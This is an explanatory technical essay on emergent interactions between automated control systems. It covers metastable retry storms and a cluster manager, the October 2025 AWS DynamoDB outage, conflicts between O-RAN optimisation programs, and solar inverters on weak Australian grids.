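An action is destabilising if it can push another component out of a good state, or leave it no better off in a bad one. Suppose an action by component 1 takes component 2 from state x to state x′. The action is destabilising at x if, in some compatible environment,

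f₂(x′) > f₂(x) = 0 or f₂(x′) ≥ f₂(x) > 0.

The second case makes the definition broad. When the server answers a retry of a request it has already answered, the retrier's list stays the same length, so the useless answer counts as destabilising.

A metastable fault is a closed chain of such actions,

S₀ → S₁ → … → Sₖ₋₁ → S₀,

in which each component has an action that affects the next one and is destabilising in at least one of its states. The retrier can overload the server with retries, and the server can fail the retrier with useless answers, so the pair contains a fault.

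A metastable failure is something that happens while the system runs. The environment stays compatible throughout, yet the components never all settle for good. In symbols, the run satisfies

□E ∧ □◇ ¬(f₀ = 0 ∧ … ∧ fₙ₋₁ = 0),

where □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", and the two together mean "again and again without end". A permanent jam fits this definition, and so does a system that keeps swinging in and out of a good state.

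### Why a fault is necessary but not sufficient

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that if compatible stabilising components can suffer a metastable failure, their combination contains a metastable fault. Their argument resembles the one Griffin and colleagues used for routing. If there is no closed chain of destabilising actions, at least one component has no neighbour that can destabilise it, so its potential falls to zero and stays there. That component is then part of a well-behaved environment for the others, and the same argument can be repeated until every component has settled.

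A metastable fault, like a dispute wheel, is a warning sign, but a system that contains one may run well for years. Its components also take actions that help one another, such as the server's first answer to a request. Queues, timers and the operating system determine whether the helpful or harmful actions come first. If the helpful ones come first for long enough, one component settles, which helps its neighbours settle too. If the harmful ones come first, they keep the potentials above zero, which produces more harmful actions.

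An earlier paper, *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025), proved only that such a failure requires a feedback loop. This is a weak test because feedback loops are common in software. Even a plain queue has one, since its length depends on its length a moment earlier, but it does not fail in this way. The newer theorem lets engineers ignore any loop in which at least one link can never do harm.

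### A retry storm, step by step

In the researchers' simulation of a retry storm, the server can handle 35 requests per step, and 30 new ones arrive each step. The retrier resends any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. The server keeps new requests and retries in one queue and handles them in order of arrival. Normally it has spare capacity and nothing times out.

Suppose demand doubles from 30 to 60 per step, then returns to 30 after either four or eight steps. The table shows the server's backlog after each surge. The surge size and the figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

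| After step | Backlog, four-step surge | Backlog, eight-step surge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 80 | 200 |
| 12 | 60 | 365 |
| 16 | 40 | 465 |
| 20 | 20 | 600 |
| 24 | 0 | 820 |

The critical backlog is about 140, because the server needs four steps to work through that many requests. The shorter surge never builds a backlog that large, so the server answers every request before the timer runs out, and the backlog shrinks by five per step.

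The longer surge makes requests near the back of the queue wait more than four steps, so the retrier sends them again. Once every new request waits that long, each one brings at least one retry. At least 60 messages then arrive per step, as many as during the surge, although clients have gone back to making 30 requests per step. The queue grows, waiting times lengthen, and each request begins to produce a second retry. In steps 20 to 24, the server handles 175 messages, of which only 60 are first-time requests. The rest repeat requests it has already answered.

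*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behaviour under less regular conditions. It simulates a server that handles an average of 10 requests per second while 9.5 arrive at random, with a nine-second timeout and at most three retries. In one simulation, arrivals rose to 20 per second for 200 seconds. Ten minutes after demand returned to normal, the queue had still not emptied, so limiting retries does not remove the danger.

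In *MSF-Model*, Habibi, Lorido-Botran and colleagues (2023) produced a retry storm on real machines, using a database with copies on three servers. Clients sent a batch of work every 300 milliseconds and retried after 600 milliseconds. The system handled batches of 250 kilobytes but jammed at 300 kilobytes. Useful output stayed near zero when the researchers returned to 250 kilobytes, and the system recovered only when they cut the batches to 70 kilobytes. An operator who knew only that the system had worked well at 250 kilobytes would have had no reason to go so low.

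### Separate queues and backoff

The usual emergency remedy is to turn clients away. In the simulation by Alvaro and colleagues, the queue emptied quickly once they cut arrivals to 8 per second. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to reorder the work, which harms clients less.

Their preferred fix gives the server two queues and has it handle first-time requests before retries. After the eight-step surge, 200 first-time requests are waiting. The server handles 35 per step while 30 arrive, so it clears the backlog in 40 steps, however many retries are in the other queue. By then it has answered every first-time request, so the retrier has nothing left to resend.

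The other solution is exponential backoff, in which a client waits longer after each failed attempt, typically twice as long. Retries become less frequent until the server can catch up. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that backoff eliminates the failure in their model but lengthens delays.

In experiments by Habibi and colleagues, the database still jammed with backoff and a timeout of 600 milliseconds. When they lengthened the first timeout to 900 milliseconds, it jammed only at a higher load.

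The example with 30 arrivals suggests a reason for the difference. If backoff applies to each request separately, every new request still sends its first retry after four steps. One retry per request brings 60 messages per step to a server that can handle 35. Backoff clears this jam only if the client also lengthens the timeout for new requests beyond the time they spend in the queue.

### A cluster manager that put working servers to sleep

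A retry storm is recognisable as an overload, but another of the researchers' cases looked like indecision. It comes from the internal incident report of a commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users.

The platform's cluster manager keeps a minimum number of servers, called workers, active. Each active worker regularly sends the manager a heartbeat, a short signal that it is running. When a worker's heartbeats stop, the manager sends that worker a sleep command and an idle worker a wake-up command.

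After a shock in which some workers crashed, the number of active workers began to swing up and down. It kept swinging after the crashed workers had recovered, and neither program contained an obvious mistake. The cause lay in two facts that appeared in neither design. Overloaded workers missed heartbeats, perhaps because serving players left no processor time for sending them. Waking a worker also took longer than putting one to sleep, since it could involve setting up virtual machines. Together these facts produced a loop:

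1. Some workers crash, and the remaining ones take on their load.
2. The manager sends wake-up commands to idle workers, which need time to start.
3. Meanwhile, the overloaded workers miss heartbeats, and the manager puts them to sleep.
4. The new workers start in a cluster with too few active members, become overloaded and miss heartbeats in turn.

In the theory's terms, the workers' potential is the number of extra workers they need to avoid overload, and the manager's potential is how far its own count falls below the minimum. A missed heartbeat raises the manager's potential, and a sleep command to an active worker raises the workers' potential. This is the fault, and it became a failure because sleep commands took effect before the wake-up commands sent at the same time.

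The researchers' redesign changes only the timing. When a worker falls silent, the new manager starts a replacement and leaves the silent worker running for a while. If d_wakeup is the time that a wake-up takes, T is the heartbeat timeout and d′_sleep is the delay before a sleep command, the rule is

d_wakeup + T < d′_sleep.

The rule adds T to the wake-up time because wake-ups that are in progress together can finish up to T apart. Suppose waking takes 60 seconds, the timeout is 10 seconds and the manager delays sleep commands by only 61 seconds. Worker A falls silent at second 0, so its sleep command takes effect at second 61. Worker B falls silent at second 9, and its replacement is not ready until second 69. A therefore goes to sleep while the cluster is still waiting for a worker.

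If no idle worker is available, the manager leaves the silent worker active and tries again after another timeout. It also records which workers are still waking up, so that it never sends a wake-up command to a worker that is already busy. The researchers prove that enough workers are then always active or waking up. Once the minimum number is active, the overload ends, heartbeats resume and the manager no longer needs to send sleep commands.

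The designer of such a manager needs to know only that sleep commands can do harm and wake-ups help, not that overload stops heartbeats. This matters because people may not discover that link until after an incident. However, the redesign keeps workers that really are malfunctioning in service longer, a drawback the proof leaves out.

The proof also relies on the simplifying assumptions that all crashed workers eventually recover, messages about state changes always arrive, and overload disappears the moment enough workers are active. In real clusters, workers may need time to clear a backlog, and a delay based only on the wake-up time and the timeout might then be too short.

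### What the theory requires

Engineers can sometimes remove a fault altogether. Farahbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a website that keeps recent answers in a cache, a fast store that handles most requests in place of the database. If the cache loses its contents, every request goes to the database, which slows down. The web server times out slow requests without saving their answers, so the cache stays empty and the database stays overloaded. The researchers' fix is to exempt some randomly chosen requests from the timeout, so that their answers refill the cache and break the loop.

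Engineers can find such a fix only if the fault shows up in a model of the components. To check for faults, engineers need each component's possible states and actions, and a suitable potential function. They can test one pair of components at a time, but somebody must know which pairs affect each other.

In 2011, Khan and colleagues described an incident in which two programs affected each other through temperature. Such a link can escape notice because designers of server software rarely model temperature. After the air conditioning failed, a processor overheated, and a thermal manager put the machine to sleep to cool it. A load balancer then classified the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work, which heated it again.

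The theorem also assumes that when several components act at once, the outcome is the same as if they had acted one after another in some order. Without this assumption, one cannot tell how much each action contributed. If each controller's measurement and correction count as one action, the load balancer and power optimiser in Ford's example break the assumption, because both respond to the same stale reading. In that case the theorem does not directly cover Ford's example, one of the simplest cases of emergent coupling, although Farahbakhsh and colleagues list it among earlier instances of metastability.

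A smaller gap is that the proof assumes a potential that keeps falling will reach zero. This holds for whole numbers, such as a count of queued requests, but a quantity such as temperature could fall by ever smaller amounts and never reach zero.

The definition also requires a failure to last forever, which no operator can observe. Alvaro and colleagues instead define metastability by how long a system is likely to stay in a bad state. This lets them estimate recovery times, but their abstract model was accurate only after they adjusted it to match simulations of the particular system.

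### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted its data centres in northern Virginia for more than fourteen hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how the fault began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which turns names into numerical addresses. AWS runs so many load balancers that software has to keep their directory entries up to date. One component, the planner, regularly produces a plan listing the load balancers for each entry and the share of traffic each balancer should get. Another component, the enactor, writes the plans into the directory. Three copies of the enactor work independently in separate groups of data centres, so that the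 work continues if one fails.

An enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through the entries one by one. When it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than its own.

On the night of 19 October, one enactor was unusually slow. According to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of a talk by Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team, it had trouble getting the lock that allows only one enactor to change an entry at a time. The following events then happened in an unlucky order:

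1. The planner produced many newer plans while the slow enactor was still working through an old one.
2. A faster enactor applied one of the newest plans to every entry and began its clean-up.
3. The slow enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
4. The faster enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use.

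The deletion removed every address from the entry, so programs that looked up DynamoDB in the region got an empty answer and could not connect. The deletion also left the records in a state that prevented any enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the entry by hand.

They restored the directory in about two and a half hours, but most of the outage was still to come.

| Time (Pacific) | Event |
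|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's directory entry becomes empty |
| 12:38 am | Engineers trace the outage to DNS |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the entry, and server management jams soon afterwards |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting the jammed machines |
| 5:28 am | Server management recovers, leaving a backlog of network updates |
| 6:52 am | Monitoring detects failing health checks in the load-balancing service |
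| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off automatic failover |
| 10:36 am | Network updates return to normal speed |
| 2:20 pm | AWS counts the event as over |

The jam was in the DropletWorkflow Manager, which manages the physical machines on which AWS runs customers' virtual servers. It holds a lease on each machine and renews it every few minutes through a check that depends on DynamoDB. During the outage, leases slowly expired. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but AWS cannot start a new one on a machine without a lease.

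When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole region. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse". It closely resembles the retry storm, because the repeated work alone kept the manager overloaded after the original cause had gone. The engineers had no established procedure for this, and recovered by restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues.

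New virtual servers could then start, but the system that sent them their network settings had hours of updates to catch up on. Many servers therefore started without a working connection. This was an ordinary backlog, and it cleared once the engineers reduced the load.

It nevertheless set off another loop, in the service that spreads traffic over customers' servers. A health checker tests each server and load balancer and removes from the directory any that fail. It was now testing virtual servers that had not yet received their network settings, so healthy equipment alternately failed and passed. The constant removals and returns overloaded the health checker and delayed its checks. The delays triggered automatic failover, which took whole groups of load balancers out of service and left some applications without enough capacity for their traffic.

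Like the gaming platform's cluster manager, the health checker wrongly treated a delay as a breakdown and withdrew equipment that worked. The damage spread further when failed checks led to the shutdown of virtual servers that Lambda, a service for running customers' code, depended on. Lambda could not replace them because new virtual servers were still hard to start.

The outage spread between services mainly as a cascade, while the feedback loops inside individual services kept the trouble going after its cause had ended. Porter and Charapko (2025), in *When the Cure Is Worse than the Disease*, describe a worse pattern, using a worldwide messaging system as their example. One system's recovery places extra load on the next, and this load grows at each step and can return to systems that had already recovered. The AWS outage seems not to have reached that stage, since AWS does not report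 that the later trouble brought DynamoDB's directory down again.

### Ordinary bug or emergent coupling?

AWS attributes the outage to a "latent race condition", an error that appears only when concurrent operations happen in a particular order. Race conditions are one of the oldest kinds of programming mistake, and there is a good case for treating this one as just an ordinary bug.

*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) traces the outage to a classic flaw, a gap between checking a condition and acting on it, and argues that anyone familiar with concurrent programs could foresee the result. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) built a small model with one planner and two enactors and used a program to explore every possible order of events. The program found a run in which the slower enactor applies plan 3 after the faster one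 has applied plan 4, and the faster enactor's clean-up then deletes plan 3. When Younas made each enactor's steps indivisible, the error disappeared.

The relations between the components support the same conclusion. The enactors were copies of one company's program. Their designers knew that they would all write to the same directory, and provided locks and checks to handle this. The coupling was part of the design, but the protection against its dangers was faulty. There was no feedback loop either, since the empty entry resulted from a single sequence of events. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also distinguish race conditions from metastable faults, although they count both as failures of interaction. Fixing a race requires indivisible operations, while fixing a metastable fault requires a better order of work.

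The case for emergent coupling rests on how the race entered the system. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), a blog post on Howard's talk, reports that AWS built a formal model of the system after the outage and found that the original design did not contain the race, which entered through later, incremental changes. A formal check of the original design would therefore not have found it. If AWS approved those changes one at a time without reviewing the whole system, the changes were separately authorised even though they had a single owner.

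The post also points out that AWS had added all five contributing mechanisms to make the system more reliable: the duplicate enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the ability to return to an earlier plan. Each guarded against a failure that engineers had foreseen, but together they produced an unforeseen one, much as Perrow warned that safety precautions could.

Younas acknowledges the benefit of hindsight, which weakens the claim that the flaw was easy to foresee. Both models start from AWS's account of what went wrong and include only the parts that mattered. An engineer reviewing one of the changes beforehand would have had to know which parts to model and that an enactor could fall many plans behind.

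Even so, "bug" is the better name for the race itself. The enactors shared the directory by design, and one owner could see and correct all the code. The history of small changes explains why AWS missed the flaw, but many ordinary bugs have a similar history.

The later health-check failures are a stronger example of emergent coupling. The health checker removed equipment that failed its test, as designed, and the network system processed its updates as fast as it could. AWS's account describes no error in either program comparable to the race condition. The failures arose because the health checker treated delays in the network system as equipment breakdowns.

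AWS's planned repairs reflect this difference. It switched off the directory software worldwide and promised to fix the race condition and add protection against wrong plans. It also promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. That limit is more like the cluster manager's delayed sleep commands than a bug fix, because it restrains an action that is normally useful. AWS could impose this limit, and could switch off automatic failover during the outage, because it owned every system involved.

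## Mobile networks run by competing optimisation programs

Like AWS, a mobile operator owns its systems and can switch off any program that controls them. But those programs increasingly come from different suppliers, and the operator usually cannot see how they work. One program can improve the measure its designers cared about while undoing another program's settings or worsening its results.

### From manual tuning to installable programs

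A mobile network consists of cells, each with a base station that connects nearby phones. Each cell has settings for its transmission power, the tilt of its antennas and the point at which a phone moves to a neighbouring cell (a handover). Engineers used to retune these settings by hand. With 4G, the standards body 3GPP introduced self-organising networks, in which automatic functions do the tuning. *Particle Swarm Optimization for Mobility Load Balancing SON in LTE Networks* (2014) attributes operators' interest to the growing complexity of networks and pressure to cut running costs.

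*From 4G to 5G* (2017) traces two of these functions to Release 9 of 3GPP's standards. Mobility load balancing moves users from congested cells to quieter ones, and mobility robustness optimisation adjusts handovers so that fewer fail. A single manufacturer usually supplied all the functions in a network, so it could work out in advance how they would interact.

The open radio access network, or O-RAN, gives up that advantage in return for more choice. It divides the base station into parts with open interfaces and adds controllers on which an operator can install programs from any vendor. Programs called xApps run on a fast controller and respond within 10 milliseconds to one second, while rApps run on a slower controller and mostly set policies. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites industry estimates that more than 50 vendors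 are developing such programs and that a controller in a dense network may host hundreds of xApps. Many of these programs learn from data, so even their vendors cannot list every response in advance.

### Load balancing against handover protection

The standard conflict concerns a number called the cell individual offset. In simplified form, a phone moves to a neighbouring cell when

neighbour's signal > current cell's signal + offset + margin.

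With a margin of 3 decibels (dB) and an offset of 0, a phone leaves its cell once the neighbour's signal is 3 dB stronger. If the cell is crowded, the load-balancing function might lower the offset to −5 dB, so that phones leave while the neighbour's signal is still 2 dB weaker. This relieves the crowded cell, but some phones lose their connection because they moved too early. The handover function detects these failures and raises the offset again. Phones then stay longer in the crowded cell, so the load-balancing function lowers the offset once more. Each change makes sense for the function that makes it, but neither function meets its goal for long.

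Two controllers can share a setting without trouble if each acts only when a measure leaves its acceptable range and some values of the setting satisfy both. Wadud and colleagues describe a 2026 analysis of such controllers by Zolghadr and colleagues. The figures below are illustrative.

| Traffic | Offsets that keep load acceptable | Offsets that keep handovers acceptable | Offsets that satisfy both |
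|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | −1 dB or lower | −3 dB or higher | −3 to −1 dB |
| Heavy | −5 dB or lower | −3 dB or higher | none |

In moderate traffic, the two functions can settle unless their steps are too large. If each moves the offset in 4 dB steps, the offset jumps between 0 and −4 dB and misses the acceptable range. Smaller steps fix this, as lower gains would in Ford's cloud example. In heavy traffic, no stable setting exists, as in BAD GADGET, and smaller steps only slow the oscillation. The same two programs could pass months of testing and then conflict on one busy evening. Zolghadr's team confirmed the approach in simulation but has not shown that it holds for programs that learn.

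When one company designs both functions, it can limit load balancing to offsets that are safe for handovers, as Huang and Chen did in a 2018 simulation. Tall, Combes and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed coordination of self-organizing mechanisms in communication networks*, proposed a more general remedy, which treats the functions as linked control loops. A small example, again illustrative, shows the idea. Let x₁ and x₂ be the distances of two settings from their best values, and suppose the two functions propose to change them at the rates

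p₁ = −x₁ + 2x₂ and p₂ = −x₂ + 2x₁.

If only the first function runs and x₂ stays at 0, x₁ shrinks to 0. The second function is just as stable on its own. But if both run and both settings are 1 unit off, each changes at a rate of −1 + 2 = 1, so both move further away at growing speed. The remedy is to give each setting a weighted mixture of the two proposals:

rate of x₁ = −(p₁ + 2p₂)/3 = −x₁

rate of x₂ = −(2p₁ + p₂)/3 = −x₂.

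Both settings now return to their best values. Tall and colleagues call the table of weights a coordination matrix. Calculating it requires knowing how strongly each setting affects the other function, and perhaps nobody knows this when the xApps come from competing vendors.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

O-RAN's specifications divide conflicts between xApps into three classes:

- **Direct:** two xApps request different values for the same setting, as when load-balancing and handover xApps both change the offset. The later request replaces the earlier one, and the xApp that made the earlier request gets no notice.
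- **Indirect:** two xApps change different settings that engineers know to affect the same part of the network's behaviour. For example, tilting an antenna and changing the offset both shift the boundary where handovers happen.
- **Implicit:** one xApp harms another's results through a link that nobody has recorded. For example, an energy-saving xApp switches off one of a cell's carriers (a band of radio frequencies), which leaves less capacity for an xApp that protects users' data speeds.

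A controller can find a direct conflict by comparing requests, and an indirect one by consulting a list of known effects. For an implicit conflict, it has nothing to compare before the programs run. The energy-saving xApp changes a setting that no other xApp uses, and the only recorded effect is lower power consumption. The conflict becomes visible when data speeds fall, but the xApp responsible for speed still has no information about the cause.

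The boundary between indirect and implicit conflicts therefore depends on what engineers have written down. Any radio engineer could predict that switching off a carrier reduces capacity, but the resulting conflict counts as implicit until somebody records that link, and as indirect afterwards. The implicit class includes foreseeable couplings that were left off the list as well as ones that nobody foresaw.

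Conflicts can also arise between layers of the design. An xApp can contradict an rApp's policy within a fraction of a second, long before the rApp updates that policy. Two fast controllers in different places can conflict too if they manage neighbouring cells.

### Tables that link settings to performance

*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes a detector that relies on tables in the controller's database. They record which xApps change each setting, which performance measures each setting affects and which xApp is responsible for each measure. A small version might look like this:

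| Setting | xApps that change it | Known effects |
|---|---|---|
| Handover offset | Load balancing, handover protection | Cell load, handover failures |
| Antenna tilt | Coverage | Signal coverage, handover failures |
| Carrier on or off | Energy saving | Power consumption |

A monitor compares every measure with its target. When a measure misses its target, the detector finds the setting an xApp changed most recently and looks it up in a table that links settings to measures. The table links antenna tilt to handover failures, so if these failures rise just after the coverage xApp tilts an antenna, the detector reports an indirect conflict with the handover xApp. The table has no link between switching off a carrier and data speeds. If speeds fall just after the energy-saving xApp switches off a carrier, the detector reports an implicit conflict under the rules in *Confidence-Aware xApp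 Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026).

That label covers anything the table cannot explain. A burst of traffic just after the carrier was switched off would leave the same record, and the detector would wrongly attribute the fall to an xApp. To attribute it correctly, an operator needs an estimate of what would have happened without the change. The detector also gives its warning only after the harm has occurred. Adamczyk and Kliks (2023) designed checks for direct and indirect conflicts that run before a request takes effect, but their check for implicit conflicts can run only once the result is known. According to Wadud and colleagues, Adamczyk and Kliks did not test the implicit check in their simulation.

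Several teams have tried to fill in the missing links automatically. Santos's *O-RAN Forensics* represents xApps, settings and measures as points in a graph, where a conflict appears as a shared connection or a chain. Building the graph is the hard part. A 2026 system by Santos and colleagues learns the links, but it is trained on a table of correct answers, which an operator with unfamiliar xApps would not have.

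Reviewers disagree about GRAPHICA, another such system. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) credits it with predicting all three classes of conflict and identifying the xApps responsible, even when conflicts are rare in the data. Wadud and colleagues are more sceptical because its developers used only synthetic graphs, labelled conflicts inconsistently and did not compare it with any other detector. The first criticism is serious because a detector can score well on synthetic graphs just by recovering the rules that generated them.

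### PACIFISTA and testing before deployment

PACIFISTA, a framework that Brach del Prever and colleagues published in 2025, looks for conflicts between xApps before an operator installs them. It runs each xApp in a controlled test environment and builds a statistical profile of the settings it applies and the resulting performance. It then scores how much the profiles differ, and the operator can use this score, along with its own limits, to decide which xApps may run together.

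One common measure of this kind, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, shows how such a score works. For each possible value v of a setting, let F_A(v) be the share of the time that program A chooses v or less, and F_B(v) the same share for program B. The distance is the largest gap between them:

D = max over v of |F_A(v) − F_B(v)|.

Suppose an energy-saving program keeps transmission power at or below some level 80% of the time, and a coverage program does so 20% of the time. If no other level gives a wider gap, the distance is 0.6. A distance of 0 means the two programs' choices have the same distribution, and 1 means their choices never overlap.

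Profiling reduces testing, since an operator with 100 xApps would make 100 profiles instead of testing 4,950 pairs. But a profile made by running an xApp alone doesn't show how it responds to other programs, so two xApps with mild profiles could still oscillate when run together. The same team's *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) partly addresses this problem by predicting the xApps' joint effect from their severity scores and how often each one acts.

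The team profiled eight xApps on Colosseum, a large radio testbed, with one base station and six user devices. These profiles are stronger evidence than an invented graph, but a test with one base station cannot reproduce a conflict over handovers between cells.

### Arbitration while the programs run

A controller can also settle conflicts as requests arrive. In a design from O-RAN SC, which writes open-source software for O-RAN, an xApp can request guidance from a conflict manager before it changes anything. The manager handles only direct conflicts, in which two requests target the same setting. A stricter arrangement sends every request through a filter that blocks lower-priority xApps.

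Blocking applies one program's chosen value in full and rejects the others. Some researchers prefer a bargaining method, in which each program scores every possible value and the controller chooses the value whose scores have the highest product. In this illustrative case, the controller picks −2 dB.

| Offset | Load-balancing score | Handover score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
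| −2 dB | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| −4 dB | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

This works only if the programs report their true scores. If the load-balancing program reports 0 for the top row and 0.1 for the middle one, the products become 0, 0.07 and 0.18, and the controller picks −4 dB. The load-balancing program's true score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, while the handover program's falls from 0.7 to 0.2. Banerjee and colleagues found in a 2022 simulation of five cells that false scores could reduce overall performance by 10%. Economists have designed bargaining rules that make truthful reporting the best strategy, but Wadud and colleagues found no study that applied one to this problem. Such rules usually rely on payments, and programs in a radio network have no ready way to make them.

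Speed also limits the choice of method. ORACLE, a 2026 system that records each decision in a shared ledger so that vendors can audit it, averaged 15.4 seconds per decision. That may suit rApps, but it is far too slow for xApps.

### What the specifications require

*xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025) notes that O-RAN's architecture requires offline training and validation before an operator deploys a learned model, but that conflicts can still arise when network conditions change. The requirement concerns the quality of each model, so two xApps may both meet it and still conflict.

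The rules on conflicts are looser. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *74 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2024* (2024) announced the first technical report on them. That report covers only conflicts between xApps on the fast controller and recommends further work on binding rules. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) announced a first report on conflicts in the services that rApps use and an updated study of conflicting policies.

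A technical specification from the European standards institute ETSI goes further by defining how the fast controller can request help from xApps in detecting, avoiding or resolving a conflict, if they support this. It defines the messages but lets each implementer decide which help to use. O-RAN's October 2026 release also makes particular services in the slower management layer responsible for managing conflicts over configurations and policies.

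Wadud and colleagues report that none of these documents prescribes a single method of classifying conflicts or a common goal for resolving them. They also found no specification for conflicts between controllers. Two products can therefore both follow the specifications but resolve the same conflict differently.

### Simulations, testbeds and live networks

In 2026, AlHameed and colleagues tested ES-NAM, an energy-saving xApp, on synthetic scenarios. When another xApp objects to an energy-saving decision, ES-NAM overrides the objection only if its data on both traffic and coverage strongly support the decision. It resolved 72.9% of cases correctly, against 58.3% for the baseline. Of its overrides, 99.5% were right, but it made only 35.2% of the overrides it should have made.

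These figures fit a baseline that always gives way to objections. Objections would then be justified in 58.3% of scenarios and unjustified in the other 41.7%, and overriding 35.2% of the unjustified ones would add about 14.7 percentage points. The size of the gain would then depend on how many unjustified objections the researchers put into their scenarios.

*Multi-Agentic AI for Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) reports a much larger gain, of more than 70% in deployment accuracy over baseline methods. It uses three agents based on language models to look for conflicts and choose which programs to deploy. The test used 14 written descriptions of xApps and seven possible operator goals, with no radio measurements, so it measured how well the agents reason about descriptions, not whether a network would run better.

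Sultana and colleagues (2025) used real radio equipment. Two xApps made conflicting demands for shares of a base station's capacity, and a filter blocked the one with lower priority. Over 20 runs, data throughput was better with the filter than without it. The researchers did not measure the delay the filter added, and they tested only a direct conflict, the easiest kind to detect.

Improvements can shrink as tests become more realistic. In 2021, Banerjee and colleagues gave some programs more weight than others in the bargain over settings. This improved results by up to 7.7% in a synthetic example with two functions, but by only 2% in a simulation of a network in Hamburg.

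Of the 71 O-RAN studies that Wadud and colleagues reviewed, 41 used simulation and 19 used a working controller or testbed. All the studies of earlier self-organising networks used simulation. Armstrong and colleagues came closest to a live network, using past records from about 800 cells to predict the effects of proposed changes, but they did not make those changes. The review records no trial in an operator's live network, so it cannot show how often such conflicts affect customers. None of the reviewed studies handled an implicit conflict from start to finish on a physical controller, which would mean detecting an unrecorded side effect, tracing its cause, correcting it and confirming that the network recovered.

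## Electricity grids with thousands of independent controllers

In 2019 and 2020, engineers in south-eastern Australia found that solar farms were affecting one another through the voltage of their shared power lines, an interaction no one had designed. The engineers traced it to the farms' controllers, changed those controllers and confirmed the result with tests on the live grid. No one has yet reported doing the same on a mobile network.

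### How an inverter follows the grid

Magnetism keeps the heavy rotor of a coal, gas or hydroelectric generator spinning in step with the grid's voltage. The Australian Energy Market Commission's *System strength investigation* (2020) explains that physics determines some of such a generator's responses to a disturbance. Solar panels and batteries have no rotor. They produce direct current, which an inverter turns into alternating current by rapidly switching it on and off. An inverter's response to a disturbance depends largely on the settings of its control system.

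An inverter on a typical solar farm runs several feedback loops at once. One of them, the phase-locked loop, tracks the timing of the grid's voltage, which completes 50 cycles per second in Australia, so that the inverter can feed in current in step with it. Another loop compares the size of the voltage with a target and, if it is too low or too high, changes the inverter's reactive current. This current flows a quarter of a cycle out of step with the voltage, so it delivers no energy on average, but it raises or lowers the voltage.

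A farm's inverters track the grid voltage. Near a large power station, the farm's own current hardly changes that voltage, so the inverters can treat it as fixed, but at the end of a long line the current shifts the voltage noticeably. Engineers call this difference system strength. AEMC's *Investigation into system strength frameworks in the NEM* (2020) defines it as the overall stability of the voltage wave, including its ability to recover after a fault. A common measure is the short-circuit ratio, which compares the power the grid could deliver into a short circuit with the size of the plant connected there, and is low where the grid is weak.

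Weak grids have caused trouble in many countries. *Real-World Subsynchronous Oscillation Events in Power Grids* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists 19 oscillation events involving wind and solar farms between 2007 and 2021, and attributes 15 of them to weak grids. In Texas in 2011, maintenance on one line pushed the short-circuit ratio at a wind farm below 2, and the voltage began to swing four times a second. Slowing the farm's voltage control helped. Other research cited in the survey found that a converter could work at a ratio of only 1.3 if engineers lowered the gain of its phase-locked loop.

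The effects can reach other equipment. In 2015, wind farms in western China began to oscillate at about 30 hertz (swings per second), which matched a frequency at which the shafts of a coal-fired power station's generators naturally twist. Safety relays shut generators down, and the power sent along a long-distance line to central China fell from 4,500 to 3,000 megawatts.

### Many inverters on a weak line

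The arithmetic of Ford's two-server example also shows why the number of inverters matters. Suppose a disturbance moves the voltage away from its target, and every farm measures the gap and corrects part of it. On a strong grid, one farm's correction removes 10% of the gap. On a grid five times weaker, the same current moves the voltage five times as far, so a farm with identical settings removes 50%. The table shows how much of the gap remains after one round of corrections. A minus sign means the voltage has overshot its target.

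| Farms responding | Strong grid | Weak grid |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 50% |
| Five | 50% | −150% |

One farm settles on either grid, and five farms settle on the strong one. Five farms on the weak grid overshoot by more than the original gap, so the swings grow with each round. An engineer who studied any one of these farms alone on the weak grid would find nothing wrong. Real inverters respond continuously and in more complicated ways, but the example shows why the AEMC describes system strength as a "common pool resource". Each new farm uses some of it, leaving less margin for the farms already there.

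### Five solar farms in West Murray

West Murray is a sunny, windy region on the border of Victoria and New South Wales, far from large conventional generators. On 13 September 2019, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the power system in eastern Australia, halved the permitted output of five solar farms there. pv magazine's *Jolted AEMO radically curtails output of five large solar farms* (2019) names them as Bannerton, Broken Hill, Gannawarra, Karadoc and Wemen. Broken Hill went from 52 to 26 megawatts at noon that day, according to RenewEconomy's *AEMO slashes output of five big solar farms by half*.

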